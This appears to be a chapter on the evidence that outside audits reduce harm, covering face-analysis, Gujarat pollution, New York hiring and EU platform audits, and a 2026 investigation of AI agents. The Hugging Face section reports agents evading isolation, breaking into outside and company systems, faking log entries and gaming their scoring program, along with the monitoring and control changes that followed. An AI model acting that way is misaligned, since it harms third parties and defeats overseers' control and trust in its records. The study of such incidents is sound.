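In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test. Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50 percent, although their overall error rates were 8.66 and 6.60 percent.

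This suggests that naming the first three companies made a difference, but Amazon and Kairos were each measured only once. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50 percent at the time of the first audit, the company would have improved about as much as the audited company that improved least. The audited companies also knew what the test looked like, so they may have improved more on it than on other photographs.

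The study is good evidence that the program became more accurate, but it didn't measure harm. It counted wrong labels and did not track what happened to the people who were mislabelled. Greater accuracy may also attract more buyers, including some who use the program for surveillance.

The method would also work for some audits of reinforcement learning. An auditor could send a robot past the same 1,024 garden gates twice, just as one can test a classifier twice on the same photographs. The comparison is harder if the robot keeps learning, because its policy will have changed by the second test for many reasons besides the audit.

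### Auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that auditing can reduce harm comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment that changed the arrangement for some plants and kept it for others:

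1. Chance decided which auditor went to which plant.
2. A central fund paid the auditors.
3. Other inspectors rechecked a random selection of the auditors' reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues describe that system as largely corrupted. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, they filed 80 percent fewer falsely favourable reports, and the factories then improved their performance.

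The trial links honest reports to less pollution. But it compares two kinds of audit and has no group of unaudited plants. It also introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

A simple calculation shows why rechecking reports and having a public body pay auditors might work together. Suppose an auditor will lose 100,000 euros in future fees from a delivery robot company by reporting that its robot exceeds a limit. Inspectors recheck one report in ten, and an auditor caught lying loses a licence worth 500,000 euros. A false report then costs the auditor 50,000 euros on average and an honest one costs 100,000, so lying pays. It would stop paying if inspectors rechecked more than one report in five. If a public body assigned and paid the auditors instead, they would lose no fees by reporting honestly, and even occasional rechecks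 would be enough to make lying unprofitable.

This reasoning applies to auditors of any product, including reinforcement learning systems. Rechecking the auditors' results is harder to apply to some of these systems. An inspector can repeat a chimney measurement or a count of a robot's close passes and expect a similar result, but an AI agent that recognises a test may behave well for both the auditor and the inspector. Gujarat also had a legal pollution standard, whereas most learned policies have no legal limit for an honest auditor to check them against.

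### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires audits without most of those conditions. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

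In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgements. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions, and outsiders can't see how they decided.

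The reports that did appear were of little use to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same project, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the notices and audits or use them. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it.

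The audits did reveal possible faults. In 53 percent of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. But 83 percent lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants, which can change the result completely. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women go through, so that the women's ratio is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none went through, the true ratio would be

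(45/150) / (50/100) = 0.6.

If all 50 were women and all went through, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing applicants. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

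Other audits could hardly have revealed a fault. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the ratios come out near 1 whatever the hiring tool does. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors also decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and that they may leave out whole periods of past data if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an audit company, also list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the problems with the New York rules in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

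Companies still presented the audits as evidence that their systems had no problems. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but it did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave passing results even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had given a failing one.

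The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to a summary by DLA Piper. The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. The law allows penalties of up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025. Employers therefore risked very little by publishing nothing, and they avoided the discrimination lawsuit that a bad ratio might bring.

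The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. State auditors have since examined the AI tools the city itself uses. The city depends on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

The evidence from New York therefore includes a few published reports and some possible faults, but no repairs. For 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues found a successor from 2024, but without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a different ratio meant a different tool or different applicants. These failures of law and record-keeping would affect an audit of a reinforcement learner just as much, and the missing version numbers would be a bigger problem if the learner changed every week.

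### Recommender systems and housing advertisements

The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are more relevant to reinforcement learning because they cover recommender systems. The first reports on the largest platforms came out in late 2024, and auditors found both compliance and failures to comply. A platform that doesn't get a positive opinion has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, which New York does not require.

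As in Gujarat before the experiment, each platform chooses and pays its auditor. The Act tries to limit the conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result and excluding firms that sold the platform other services in the previous year. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Act for transparency failures, including not giving researchers access to public data. Neither this fine nor an auditor's opinion on compliance shows whether a recommender does its users less harm. Approved researchers may be able to study this with platforms' internal data, which they have been able to request since October 2025.

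Meta's housing advertisements provide better evidence about outcomes, and the learner there did use reinforcement learning. After the legal settlement, the gap between groups narrowed, though advertisers paid more per person reached. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from outside checking, because the lawsuit, the targets and the checks happened together.

### The Hugging Face investigation

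In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in unusual detail:

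| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | Longer access; OpenAI first planned two days |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| People and models | Conversations with nine researchers; GPT-5.6 Sol | The prototype behind most of the attack |
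| Questions | Seven, agreed beforehand | How training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | Control over non-public information, which OpenAI could remove |
| Money | About 400,000 dollars' worth of free computing credits | Payment, which METR's policy rules out |

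The investigators concluded that the report mentions everything important that OpenAI removed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine. The limit excluded earlier training incidents, in which agents had misused the same internal service since the spring, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after the attack.

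The investigators substantially revised their report after OpenAI gave them more transcripts. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They estimate that the final set covers a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board they had set up.

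Nobody could have read all the records in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. The records also needed checking, because agents had faked entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

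#### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the test solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score them. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but believed the program would check how they had obtained the answers and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

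Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some agents did aim to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. Both accounts may therefore be partly right. All of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote before they acted, which may be an incomplete record of why they acted.

The difference matters for prevention. If agents break in to steal answers, a developer can store the answers somewhere safer, but if they do it to deceive a scoring program, the developer has to change what earns a reward instead. Both reports cite impossible tasks as a contributing cause of the break-ins. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

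OpenAI examined the training itself, which the outsiders had no mandate to do, and found that agents had received rewards for out-of-bounds methods. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. During one of the prototype's training runs, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, especially when their intended tools didn't work. This is specification gaming of the kind seen in CoastRunners. It's the most useful finding for anyone designing constraints, but no outsider has verified it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that, unlike a request from METR, a company can't decline.

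#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's report lists restrictions on network access, stronger isolation and wider monitoring of the agents' reasoning, including during reinforcement learning. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

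OpenAI is making wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. The reward models work like a penalty. The thresholds resemble the limit in a CMDP, except that staff, not the learning algorithm, enforce them. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether a run stayed below them.

The escape of 20 September was an early test of the changes. The isolation failed again, but an alert went off after 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI had taken from the 8th to the 19th to detect suspicious activity. Two incidents are too few to show whether OpenAI's agents now do less harm. The faster detection may also owe little to the outside investigation, which OpenAI credits only with informing its own analysis.

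#### Was it independent?

In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued against calling the report independent, since OpenAI could remove material and could refuse to invite the same investigators next time. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data, and a third thought the report was much better than having only the company's account.

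Wijk and colleagues partly concede the first reader's point. They write that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment had removed one source of pressure, but they still depended on OpenAI for access. A central fund like Gujarat's would not have solved that problem, because OpenAI, unlike the plants in Gujarat, could choose whether to let auditors in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

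### Laws and promises

Several measures would make outside checks more regular. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so it has no results yet. In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The original form of SB 813, also in California, would let private bodies certify AI developers and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to seek a lenient certifier if they could choose their own.

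In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary, like the agreements that give outside evaluators access inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and no court can enforce it.

Some laws prohibit the harm directly. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois amendment, in force since January 2026, that prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires notice when employers use AI. A rejected applicant can't use New York's audit law to challenge a bad ratio, but a ban on discrimination gives the ratio legal consequences. Such a ban is hard to enforce without evidence, which audits can help supply.

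### Deterrence and false reassurance

Judged by the four results, the cases look like this:

| Case | Report | Fault found | Repair | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same test | Not measured |
| Pollution in Gujarat | Yes, more truthful under the new rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, compared with ordinary audits |
| Hiring in New York | From few employers | Possible faults | Not shown | Not measured |
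| Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Plans required | Not shown |
| Meta's housing advertisements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Smaller gap, but higher costs |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | Changes by OpenAI, unchecked by the investigators | Not shown |

Defenders of audits can reply that this way of judging them misses deterrence. A company that expects an audit may fix its product beforehand, so an audit that finds nothing may still have prevented harm. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios in the audits collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. Employers may have dropped their worst tools before the law took effect, but it seems at least as likely that those with bad results withheld them, since they risked little by doing so. Deterrence is more plausible where a bad result has consequences and the company can't choose its auditor, as in the reformed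 part of Gujarat's system.

Audits also inform people, which can be useful even before anyone has shown that they reduce harm. Without the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the motive. But weak information can reassure people too much. For example, an audit might lead the delivery company to reduce close passes from 0.04 to 0.036 a trip, and the certificate might then persuade the city to allow twice as many trips. The total number of close passes would rise by 80 percent, even though the rate per trip had fallen by 10 percent.

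None of these cases is a controlled study of auditing a reinforcement learning system. Such a study would be fairly easy for delivery robots. A city could randomly choose which districts' robots get an audit with enforceable findings, leave the others as they are, and count close passes in both groups with its own cameras. If audits reduced the rate from 0.04 to 0.03 close passes a trip, about 5,300 trips in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent trips. Trips on the same street resemble one another, so a real trial would need more trips and many districts. It would also have to count trips, in case the city let in more robots after audits made them safer.
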